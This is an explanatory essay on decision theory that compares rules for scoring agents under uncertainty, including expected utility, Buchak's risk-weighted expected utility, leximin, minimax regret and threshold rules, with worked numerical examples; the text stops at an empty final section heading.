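# Scoring agents by rules other than expected utility

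## What it means to score an agent, and how expected utility does it

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results are uncertain. We can also use its tools to judge how well an agent chooses. The agent might be a person, an investment procedure, a program that plays games, or a plant whose seeds sprout in some years and wait in others. Each meets many situations, and does well in some and badly in others. To say that one agent does better than another overall, we have to combine each agent's results into a score, or at least a place in a ranking.

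An *agent*, in what follows, is anything that acts in situations and fares better or worse in them. An *environment* is one such situation. The *evaluator* is whoever compares the agents, and a *scoring rule* is the method by which the evaluator turns an agent's results into a score or a rank. (Statisticians use the same phrase for a way of grading probability forecasts, which is a different thing.)

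The usual scoring rule is expected utility, the average of an agent's results weighted by their probability. Philosophers, economists and biologists have proposed alternatives. Some give bad results extra weight. Others rank agents first by their worst result, count the environments in which one agent beats another, or measure growth when results multiply from year to year. These rules can rank the same agents differently. Biologists have a long-running version of this dispute over how to measure fitness, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing.

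### Four choices behind a score

For example, suppose one walker always carries an umbrella and another never does. It rains with probability 0.6, and the evaluator values their days as follows.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Carries an umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves it at home | 0 | 10 |

The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which uses them for one person deciding whether to pack an umbrella. The walker with an umbrella averages 5. The walker without one averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker with the umbrella does better.

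That verdict depends on four choices, and changing any one of them can overturn it. The evaluator chose which environments to include, and on dry days alone the carrier would lose 5 to 10. The evaluator also chose how to weight the environments. If the chance of rain were 0.4, the second walker would average 6. Another choice was the rule for combining the results. Comparing only each walker's best day, which nobody recommends, would also favour the second walker.

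The fourth choice, the unit of measurement, is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats the example with different values, assigning 8 to walking dry and unburdened, 4 to walking dry with an umbrella, and 2 to getting wet. The outcomes rank in the same order as before, but now the walker who carries an umbrella averages 4 and the one who doesn't averages 4.4. On the first scale, leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day gains 5 points, the same as carrying it on a wet day. On the second scale, leaving it at home on a dry day gains 4 points, while carrying it on a wet day gains only 2. An evaluator who knows only how the outcomes rank cannot tell the two scales apart, and so cannot say which walker does better on average.

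The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the theory into three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and an aggregation norm, which is the rule that combines the other two. The list of environments is not a separate part because it usually comes with the decision. For example, someone wondering about rain already has two states in mind, rain and no rain. An evaluator comparing agents has to choose the environments as well.

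### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good a result is. For an agent *g* that gets result x₁ in environment E₁, x₂ in E₂ and so on, with probabilities *p* and utility function *u*, expected utility is

EU(g) = p(E₁)·u(x₁) + p(E₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(xₙ).

Money generally doesn't work as the unit. Daniel Bernoulli made this point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, so a rich man may sensibly buy it for 9,000. A poor man would be foolish to do the same, because the first ducats he owns matter far more to him than the last ones he might win.

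Philosophers disagree about what utility measures. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to represent preference, so one result has more utility for a person than another if that person prefers it. The philosopher John Broome reads it as objective betterness. The formula works the same way on all three readings, but the choice between them matters a good deal when someone proposes replacing the average with something else.

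On the preference reading, utilities come from choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holiday destinations. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We then offer the person a lottery between those two and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

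The two endpoints were arbitrary. Had Amsterdam been 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both. Stretching or shifting a utility scale in this way never changes a ranking by expected utility. If the evaluator doubles every number in the umbrella table and adds 3, the walkers' averages become 13 and 11, and the carrier still scores higher.

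### The agent's rule and the evaluator's rule

An evaluator can score an agent by expected utility even if the agent knows nothing about it. Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* explicitly presents expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. An evaluator can therefore score the umbrella carrier, who may act from habit, or a seed, which calculates nothing.

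An agent that chooses by expected utility can score lower on expected utility than an agent that chooses by another rule. For example, one walker maximises expected utility but believes that the chance of rain is 0.4. The walker calculates that leaving the umbrella at home is worth 6 and carrying it is worth 5, and so leaves it. The evaluator, who knows that the chance is 0.6, scores this walker 4. A second walker considers only the worst possible outcome, carries the umbrella, and scores 5. The evaluator's utilities can also differ from the agent's, since an evaluator may care about harvests or survival when the agent cares about something else. An argument that agents ought to *choose* by some rule is therefore not yet an argument that evaluators ought to *score* by it, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating the first as the second.

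### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived expected utility from conditions on preferences among lotteries. The version now standard has four such conditions, called axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a person who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.

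Continuity requires that if someone ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This means that no outcome is so terrible that a person would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its probability, and none is so wonderful that the faintest chance of it outweighs everything else. Many people think they reject continuity, because they say they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

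Independence is the axiom most responsible for making expected utility an average, and the article *Decision Theory* calls it the most controversial part of the theory. It requires that any part two lotteries have in common should not affect the preference between them. Suppose someone prefers a trip to Bangkok to a trip to Amsterdam. If a coin toss now decides whether they travel, and tails means staying at home whichever trip they chose, they should still prefer the ticket that takes them to Bangkok on heads. Applied to scoring, this means that if two agents get the same result in some environment, the evaluator can ignore that environment and compare them on the rest, however good or bad the shared result was.

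In the proof, continuity lets us replace each prize with an equally good lottery between the best prize and the worst, as with Bangkok above. Independence lets us make that replacement inside a larger lottery without changing the preferences. For example, Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff is as good as a 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best prize, which is its expected utility, and a person who satisfies the axioms prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

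A person's preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if the person ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This theorem is about coherence. It does not show that a rational person must accept the axioms, which needs separate argument, or that the person has the utilities in any deeper sense. Several philosophers have objected that the same preferences also fit someone who fails to maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, so we need a further reason to favour the expected-utility description. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences, but he had to assume preferences over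 some very odd options. One example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility takes from Savage's critics, is an act that brings total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

More important for scoring, the theorem covers one person's preferences among options and gives no way to compare utilities between people. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. An evaluator who took each agent's utilities from that agent's own preferences would have no common scale on which to rank the agents.

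The evaluator's own ranking of agents is also a kind of preference ordering, over the distributions of results that the agents produce. If it satisfies the four axioms, it too amounts to ranking by the average of some utility function. But whether the evaluator should accept the independence axiom for this purpose is the question at issue, and the agents' coherence doesn't imply that it should.

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive an observer's ranking of options for a whole society from the preferences of its individual members. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) explain, he applied the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework to both the individuals and the observer, and added an ethical premise. Without that premise, an observer could be coherent while ignoring everyone's preferences. In one of his two theorems, the premise was the Pareto principle, which requires, roughly, that the observer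 prefer whatever everyone prefers. From these assumptions he derived that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Even with it, Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not connected this kind of utility with well-being, and so had not justified utilitarianism. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends him, partly by denying that the word "well-being" had a precise quantitative meaning of its own. Sen did not dispute the mathematics, and the disagreement is about what the observer adds up, which is again the choice of unit.

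### Three agents and no dominance

Suppose there are four equally likely environments and three agents. The agents' results are already measured in utility, on one scale that the evaluator accepts for all three.

| Agent | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |

Expected utility ranks B first, then A, then C. Each has four results, which add up to 24 for B, 20 for A and 18 for C, so their averages are 6, 5 and 4.5.

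One traditional reason for accepting this order is that the agent with the higher expected score will very probably do better in the long run. By the law of large numbers, if B meets a long series of environments, each drawn independently from the four, its average result will very probably settle close to 6. But the series may have to be quite long. After ten draws, B's total is ahead of A's in only about 47 percent of cases, level in about 28 percent, and behind in the rest. After a hundred draws, B is ahead in about 85 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility lists the standard objections to the long-run argument. Many decisions, such as whom to marry, come up only once or a few times. Successive trials may not be independent, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. And results may not simply add up, since the value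 of a prize can depend on what the agent has already won. The argument is therefore good for an evaluator who is scoring a long run of independent, additive results, and much weaker otherwise.

Some comparisons do not need an average. One agent *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of result and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose an agent D scores 21, 1, 1, 0. B dominates D even though D far outscores it in the first environment, because each has one chance in four of 21, but only B is certain of at least 1. If all that matters about an agent is how likely it is to reach each level of result, and higher is better, there is no reason to prefer D to B.

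Between A, B and C there is no such easy verdict. These are their chances of reaching each level that makes a difference:

| Agent | At least 1 | At least 5 | At least 6 | At least 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

A is more likely than B to reach 5 but less likely to reach 6. A is also more likely than C to reach 1 but less likely to reach 6. B is more likely than C to reach 1 or to reach 21, but less likely to reach 5 or to reach 6. No agent dominates another, so a sensible rule could rank any pair in either order.

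One agent dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high on every scale that never gives a better result a lower number, and higher on at least one such scale. When neither agent dominates the other, their ranking can depend on the scale. If the numbers in the table were amounts of money or bushels of grain, an evaluator might use their square roots as utilities, which would put A first with an average of 2.24, ahead of B with 1.90 and C with 1.84. An evaluator who cared about almost nothing except reaching 6 would put C first.

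But the numbers are already utilities, so A can't be defended that way. On the holiday method, a scale that runs 1, 5, 21 means that a certain 5 is exactly as good as a one-in-five chance of 21 with 1 otherwise. B offers a one-in-four chance, so anyone who measured the utilities by preferences among gambles has already agreed that B is better than A. To rank A above B while keeping the numbers, an evaluator needs some other way of telling how good a result is, such as introspection or a direct judgment of its value, and a reason for combining the results by something other than their average.

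## Risk-weighted expected utility: giving the worse results more weight

Someone may accept that the numbers are right and still rank agent A, with 5 in every environment, above agent B, with 1, 1, 1 and 21, because they find B's results too uneven. The French economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that a dislike of unevenness is a separate attitude, and that expected utility cannot account for it.

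### Allais's choices

Suppose a machine draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and four options pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Option 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people choose option 1 over option 2. The chance of winning is nearly the same, and the prize is five times as large. Most people also choose option 4 over option 3, because they would rather have a certain million than run even a small risk of getting nothing.

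No set of utilities fits both choices. If option 1 has a higher average utility than option 2, then 0.1·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) is greater than 0.11·u($1m). If option 4 has a higher average utility than option 3, that same sum is less than 0.11·u($1m).

Options 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do options 3 and 4. On tickets 1 to 11, option 3 pays the same as option 1, and option 4 pays the same as option 2. Someone who ignored the tickets that make no difference would therefore choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Leonard Savage made this an axiom, the *sure-thing principle*: if two options give the same result whenever some event does not happen, a preference between them should depend only on what they give when it does. The principle is closely related to the independence axiom, and most people's choices in Allais's example violate it.

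Expected utility can describe a cautious person only as someone who values each extra dollar less than the last. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* contrasts two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility has to give both of them a utility function that flattens out as money increases, which misdescribes how Bob values money.

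It also leads to false predictions. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, at every level of wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one if the prize were a billion dollars.

Allais's own remedy was to adjust a gamble's expected utility for how spread out and how lopsided its results are. The entry on rivals to expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula. However, simple rules of this kind can favor the worse agent. Suppose we score agents by their average result minus one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. An agent with results 5, 5, 5 and 25 averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 8.7, so it scores 1.3. A scores 5, even though the other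 agent does at least as well in every environment.

### Buchak's formula

Buchak, a philosopher, builds the attitude to risk into the rule for combining results. For a gamble with two possible results, expected utility is the worse result plus the product of the possible improvement and its probability, p. A coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where *r* is called the risk function. If r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.

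With more results, the procedure is as follows. Order the results from worst to best and start with the worst, which the agent is sure to reach. Add the step up to the next result, multiplied by *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. Then add the next step in the same way, until you reach the top. If x₁ is the worst result, xₙ the best, and Pᵢ the probability of getting at least xᵢ, risk-weighted expected utility is

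REU(g) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function *r* must never decrease, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A convex *r*, such as p², curves upwards, so unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability. A concave *r*, such as the square root of p, gives them more weight than their probability.

B's worst result is 1, and it has a one-in-four chance of getting 20 more. With r(p) = p², B scores 1 + (1/16) × 20 = 2.25. Agent C gets 6 in three environments and 0 in the fourth, so it scores 0 + (9/16) × 6 = 3.375. A gets the same result in every environment, so its score equals that result.

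| Agent | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2.25 | 11 |
| C | 4.5 | 3.375 | 5.2 |

An evaluator needs only a little caution to rank A above B. A scores higher whenever r(1/4) is below 1/5, meaning that the evaluator values a one-in-four chance of the prize less than a guaranteed fifth of it. C can also rank first. If r(1/4) is 0.15 and r(3/4) is 0.9, then C scores 5.4, A scores 5 and B scores 4.

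We can also write this calculation as a weighted average. With r(p) = p² and four equally likely environments, an agent's worst result gets a weight of 7/16, the next 5/16, the next 3/16 and the best 1/16. The weights depend on how each agent's own results rank, so the same environment can have different weights for different agents. The fourth environment, where B does best and C does worst, has a weight of 1/16 in B's score and 7/16 in C's. An evaluator using this rule therefore can't know an environment's weight until they have the agent's results.

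The formula also allows Allais's choices. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to a million dollars and 2 to five million. Option 1 then scores 0.02 and option 2 scores 0.0121, while option 3 scores 0.9901 and option 4 scores 1. A convex *r* does not guarantee these choices, because option 3 would beat option 4 if five million dollars had utility 5 instead of 2.

Buchak says that *r* is separate from both beliefs and desires. Two people can agree on how likely each result is and how good it would be, and still disagree about whether to secure a decent minimum or go for something better. She thinks rationality does not settle this disagreement, just as it does not tell people what to want. This view is natural for people choosing for themselves, but it is less help to an evaluator, who has to choose one *r* for all the agents and justify it. The main constraint on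 that choice is stochastic dominance. If *r* is strictly increasing, an agent that dominates another always ranks above it.

### Quiggin, Yaari and the measurement of utility

The economist John Quiggin published the formula before Buchak did, in 1982, and called it "anticipated utility". It belongs to a family called rank-dependent theories, in which the weight of a result depends on its rank among the possible results as well as its probability. Quiggin took the probabilities as given. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a version that puts weights directly on events, for cases where people have no definite probabilities. Buchak's version separates a person's probabilities from their risk function, so we can distinguish someone who thinks a good result unlikely from someone who thinks it likely but gives it little weight.

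Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 is the special case in which utility is the amount of money. Expected utility explains caution by having each extra unit of money add less utility, whereas Yaari's theory explains it by reweighting the probabilities. The two theories can rank agents differently even when both penalize risk. If the agents' results are bushels of grain, averaging their square roots gives the ranking A, B, C, as we saw. Using the amounts themselves with r(p) = p² gives A, C, B.

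Risk-weighting also changes how we should measure utility, because the usual method doesn't separate how much the traveller values Bangkok from their attitude to risk. That method gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4 because the traveller found it as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. But if the traveller's risk function is p², that lottery is worth only (3/4)² = 9/16, so Bangkok's utility is also 9/16.

Buchak's method separates them by comparing trade-offs between gambles whose events have the same order from worst to best. Suppose a coin flip pays $60 on heads and $20 on tails, and someone is indifferent between keeping those prizes and changing them to $70 and $15. Suppose the person is also indifferent when the same cut in the tails prize comes with a rise in the heads prize from $70 to $82. Heads has the same weight throughout, so the two rises must be worth the same to that person. An evaluator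 who measures results this way can put A above B without contradiction.

### What it costs to give up the sure-thing principle

*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs, 2015) argues that people who violate the principle can end up following a strategy that does worse than some available alternative in every possible state.

Suppose the person with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 holds option 4 in Allais's example. Someone will tell her whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, and if it is, she may switch to option 3. Option 3 would then offer a 10/11 chance of five million dollars, which she scores at 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65. She scores the million from option 4 at 1, so she would switch. Before the draw, however, she prefers option 4. If she can predict that she will switch, she will pay a small fee to have the offer withdrawn, and end up with a million dollars minus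 the fee whatever the ticket. She could have had the whole million by paying nothing and refusing to switch.

Decision theorists call a person *sophisticated* if she predicts her own later choices and plans around them, and *resolute* if she picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. A resolute person keeps the fee and the million. But when the time comes, she has to act against what she then prefers, and several philosophers doubt that this is rational. Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that people who use her rule are rational, over time as well as in single choices, though she accepts that Briggs has identified some real drawbacks.

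This objection applies to agents who choose by the rule. An evaluator who scores whole strategies by it will correctly rank the resolute person above the one who paid the fee. But evaluators have a problem close to another of Briggs's complaints, that the parts of a gamble no longer have stable values. If options 3 and 4 are two agents and the tickets are a hundred environments, agent 3 scores 1.65 on the first eleven environments and agent 4 scores 1. They tie on the other eighty-nine, but over all hundred agent 4 wins, 1 to 0.99. So an agent can win one batch of tests, tie on the other, and still lose overall. Combining separate batches therefore requires the full list of results, not just the batch scores.

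Mixing options also causes trouble. *Betweenness* requires that someone indifferent between two options should not mind tossing a coin to decide between them. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) defends it as a requirement of rationality and points out that Buchak's theory violates it. With r(p) = p², a certain 25 and a coin flip between 0 and 100 both score 25. An agent that picks between them with equal probability gets 0 a quarter of the time, 25 half the time and 100 a quarter of the time, and scores only 18.75. It's hard to see why an agent that randomly imitates one of two equally good agents should be worse than either, unless the extra uncertainty is bad in itself.

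### Redescribing the results

Defenders of expected utility also answer Allais by arguing that he described the results too coarsely. Someone who takes option 3 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and also regrets having given up a certain million. If we count that as a different and worse result than getting nothing from option 1, both of the popular choices can maximise expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two worries about this strategy. If we may redescribe results freely, the theory rules out almost no choices. The strategy also requires preferences about impossible things, such as being certain to get nothing and to regret gambling away a sure million.

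Richard Pettigrew proposed a more disciplined redescription, which Buchak discusses in her reply to him and Briggs. He treats each result as belonging to the option that produced it, and adjusts its value so that an ordinary average gives the risk-weighted score. For B, with r(p) = p², the result 21 has a probability of 1/4 but a weight of only 1/16, so its value is cut to a quarter, or 5.25. The result 1 has a probability of 3/4 and a weight of 15/16, so its value rises to 1.25. The average is then 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 5.25 = 2.25, as before. Buchak had thought no such scheme could work, because the values of tied results would depend on the order in which they were listed, but Pettigrew solved this by pooling the ties.

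Her remaining objection is that the new values make no sense as values. In one of her examples, an option gives utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The new values are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best result gets the lowest value. Subtracting 5 from the original utilities should make no difference, since the zero point is arbitrary. But the new values then become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best result gets the highest value.

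This seems to me a good objection, and it is stronger for evaluators than for choosers. 

Someone comparing agents needs a result of 21 to count the same whichever agent gets it. On Pettigrew's scheme, it counts as 5.25 when B gets it and as a different number when another agent does. The evaluator still takes an average, but of numbers that already include the effect of the risk function.

Pettigrew also argues that expected utility gives better estimates. Suppose a fair coin decides two bets, one paying 100 on heads and the other paying 100 on tails, and a third option pays 50 either way. Expected utility values all three at 50. Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² values the bets at 25 each and the third option at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for the risk-weighted values. Buchak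 replies that this argument concerns the accuracy of a whole set of valuations, so it doesn't show that anyone will choose a dominated option. The argument is a good reason to use the average when a score is supposed to predict an agent's results, but a much weaker one when the score is supposed to grade them.

### Weighting single results or totals

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) uses this story to argue that Buchak's theory comes close to expected utility.

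Suppose the colleague values money in proportion to its amount and has r(p) = p². One bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so he refuses it. But if he applies the formula to the total from several bets, the score per bet improves because extreme totals become unlikely.

| Number of bets | Scored one at a time, then added | Total scored once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | −50 | −12.50 |
| 3 | −75 | 9.38 |
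| 100 | −2,500 | about 4,155 |

Thoma gives 4,004.56 for the last figure, but the formula yields about 4,155. The difference doesn't affect her argument. As the number of bets grows, the score per bet approaches the bet's ordinary average, $50.

She argues that everyone is in the colleague's position. People choose how to travel to work and where to eat lunch every day, and most of these choices carry small risks. If rational people should consider everything relevant to a decision, and later gambles affect the value of the present one, they should consider all these gambles together. If they are also resolute, they will then treat small risks almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Buchak could reply that people are free to consider their choices one at a time. But then the same person, with the same *r*, might cycle to work when planning two days together and take the less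 reliable train when planning three, so *r* would no longer describe a settled attitude to risk.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that long-run arguments of this kind do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion. Thoma's conclusion is also limited to small stakes. It requires many reasonably independent gambles, none of which dominates the total, and a choice of career or a dangerous operation may not meet these conditions.

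Suppose each agent meets a series of environments, drawn independently from the original four, and r(p) = p². An evaluator can score each environment separately and add the scores, or add the results and score the total. Both methods give the same score under expected utility, but they may not under risk-weighted expected utility, so the evaluator has to choose between them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
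| 10 environments, scored separately | 50 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| 10 environments, total scored once | 50 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| 100 environments, scored separately | 500 | 225 | 337.5 |
| 100 environments, total scored once | 500 | 551 | 435 |

When each environment is scored separately, the agents always rank A, C, B. When their totals are scored instead, they rank A, B, C after ten environments and B, A, C after a hundred, with B overtaking A at the twenty-fourth. Expected utility ranks them B, A, C in every case, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

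If each agent instead meets each of the four environments exactly once, the totals carry no risk. B's total is certain to be the highest, so B comes first whatever the risk function. An evaluator who still puts A first must care about how evenly the results are spread across environments. That can be reasonable if each environment affects a different person, because B then gives one person a great deal and three people very little, and its higher total may not justify that. But this is a judgment about fairness, and the evaluator can't defend it by pointing out that people are allowed to be cautious with their own money. If all the results go into one store that the agent lives on, the total is what matters, and scoring environments separately penalises B for variation that mostly cancels out.

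### Infinite weights

Buchak's theory includes, as an extreme case, the rule that ranks agents only by their worst result. In this case r(p) is 0 unless p is 1. Because r is flat below p = 1, improving the results above the worst one doesn't change an agent's score. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, found a way to give the worst result absolute priority without ignoring the others.

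Buchak's weights run from 0 to 1. Easwaran lets them run over any interval. A different finite interval only changes the units, but an infinite one gives new rules. For example, if r(p) = −log(1 − p), then r(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the worst result has infinite weight and every other result has a finite, positive weight. The agent with the better worst result always ranks higher. If two agents have the same worst result, we set that result to zero, which removes it from the calculation, and compare what is left.

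C has results 6, 6, 6 and 0, and D has 21, 1, 1 and 0, so their worst results are equal. Using natural logarithms, C scores 8.3 on the other three results and D scores 7.1, so C ranks higher. If D's best result were 31 instead of 21, D would score 10.0 and rank higher. A rule based only on the worst result would rank C and D equally in both cases. A rule that broke ties by the next-worst result would rank C higher in both cases, however large D's best result became.

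These rules never prefer a dominated agent, because they give every result some positive weight. Easwaran also checks them against the axioms from which Buchak derives her theory. When only one position has infinite weight, his rules violate only the two axioms meant to rule out infinite weights, while ranking by the worst result alone violates more of the axioms.

The infinite weight can also go at the middle of the ordering. The rule then ranks agents first by their median result, so C comes out on top with 6, followed by A with 5 and B with 1. If the infinite weight goes at both ends, the best and worst results both get absolute priority. Such a rule cannot rank A against B, because B's best result is better than A's but its worst result is worse.

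## Lexical and worst-case rules: when one criterion comes first

*Maximin* ranks agents by their worst result alone, which is the simplest way to give bad results absolute priority. A's worst result is 5, B's is 1 and C's is 0, so maximin ranks them A, B, C.

### The worst result

Under maximin, an agent with results 5, 5, 5 and 25 ties with A. *Leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the agents' worst results, then their second-worst, and so on until the results differ. Here A loses on the fourth comparison. A, B and C all have different worst results, so leximin ranks them as maximin does.

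A *lexical* rule compares agents on one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. "Leximin" is short for "lexicographic maximin".

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes another way to break ties, a relative of leximin called the protective criterion. It ignores every state in which two options give the same result and compares their worst results in the remaining states. In one of the paper's examples, the first option pays 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states, and the second pays 30, 10, 70 and 10. Ignoring the first state, the worst result is 10 for both, so the protective criterion leaves them tied. Leximin prefers the first option because it pays 10 only once.

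However, because leximin counts cases, its ranking can depend on how the evaluator divides them. Suppose one agent scores 1 in rain and 5 when it is dry, and another scores 5 in rain and 1 when it is dry. Leximin ranks them equally. If the evaluator now lists light rain and heavy rain separately, the agents score 1, 1, 5 and 5, 5, 1, and leximin ranks the second agent higher, although only the list has changed.

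Economists developed these rules for "complete uncertainty", in which nobody can assign probabilities to the states. They also need very little information about utility. In the umbrella example, expected utility favoured a different walker on each scale. On both scales, maximin favours the walker with the umbrella, by 5 to 0 and by 4 to 2, because it uses only the order of the results.

One milder rule, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores an agent by a weighted average of its worst and best results. If the best result has weight α, A scores 5 and B scores 1 + 20α, so B ranks above A when α is above one fifth. An evaluator with a rough idea of the probabilities can instead score each agent by its lowest average across all the probabilities that seem reasonable. Suppose environments 1 to 3 are equally likely, and the fourth has a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.25. B's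 average could then be as low as 3 and C's as low as 4.5, while A's is always 5, so the ranking is A, C, B.

### The largest regret

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each agent with its competitors. An agent's regret in an environment is the gap between its result and the best result any agent gets there. The agent with the smallest maximum regret across environments ranks first.

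| Agent | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

The ranking is B, A, C. Maximin puts A first because B does badly in three environments, but B falls only 5 short of the best result in those environments, while A falls 16 short in the fourth.

An agent's regret depends on which other agents are in the comparison. Suppose we add D, which scores 21, 1, 1 and 0. The best result in the first environment rises from 6 to 21, so B's largest regret rises to 20 while A's stays at 16. A now ranks above B, even though neither agent's results have changed and B stochastically dominates D.

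This may not matter to someone who is choosing once from a fixed list and wants to know how much worse a choice could turn out than the alternatives. It is a serious defect in a long-running ranking, because anyone could change the order of the top agents by entering a poor one.

Regret also depends on the size of the differences between results, not only on their order. In the umbrella example, both walkers have a largest regret of 5 on the first scale, so they tie. On the second scale, the walker without the umbrella does better because her largest regret is smaller, 2 rather than 4. We usually measure such differences by asking people about gambles with known probabilities, and Blume and colleagues remark that this makes them strange to use in a theory that does without probabilities.

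### A threshold first, then the average

Lexical rules can also use probabilities. The economist John Chipman modelled an investor who minimises the chance of ruin and, among investments with the same chance of ruin, maximises expected wealth. He also considered people who maximise the chance of reaching some target and only then look at expected utility. He suggested that this could explain why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

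Suppose we rank agents by their probability of scoring at least 2, and break ties by the mean. A always reaches 2, C does so three times in four and B once in four, so the ranking is A, C, B. This ranking depends heavily on the threshold.

| Probability of scoring at least… | A | B | C | Ranking, with ties broken by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 75% | B, A, C |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 75% | A, C, B |
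| 6 | 0% | 25% | 75% | C, B, A |
| 10 | 0% | 25% | 0% | B, A, C |

Each of the three agents comes first at some threshold and last at another. The evaluator therefore needs to choose the threshold for a reason that does not depend on which agent comes first. Bankruptcy is a good reason, because a bankrupt firm can't go on trading.

### What happens without continuity

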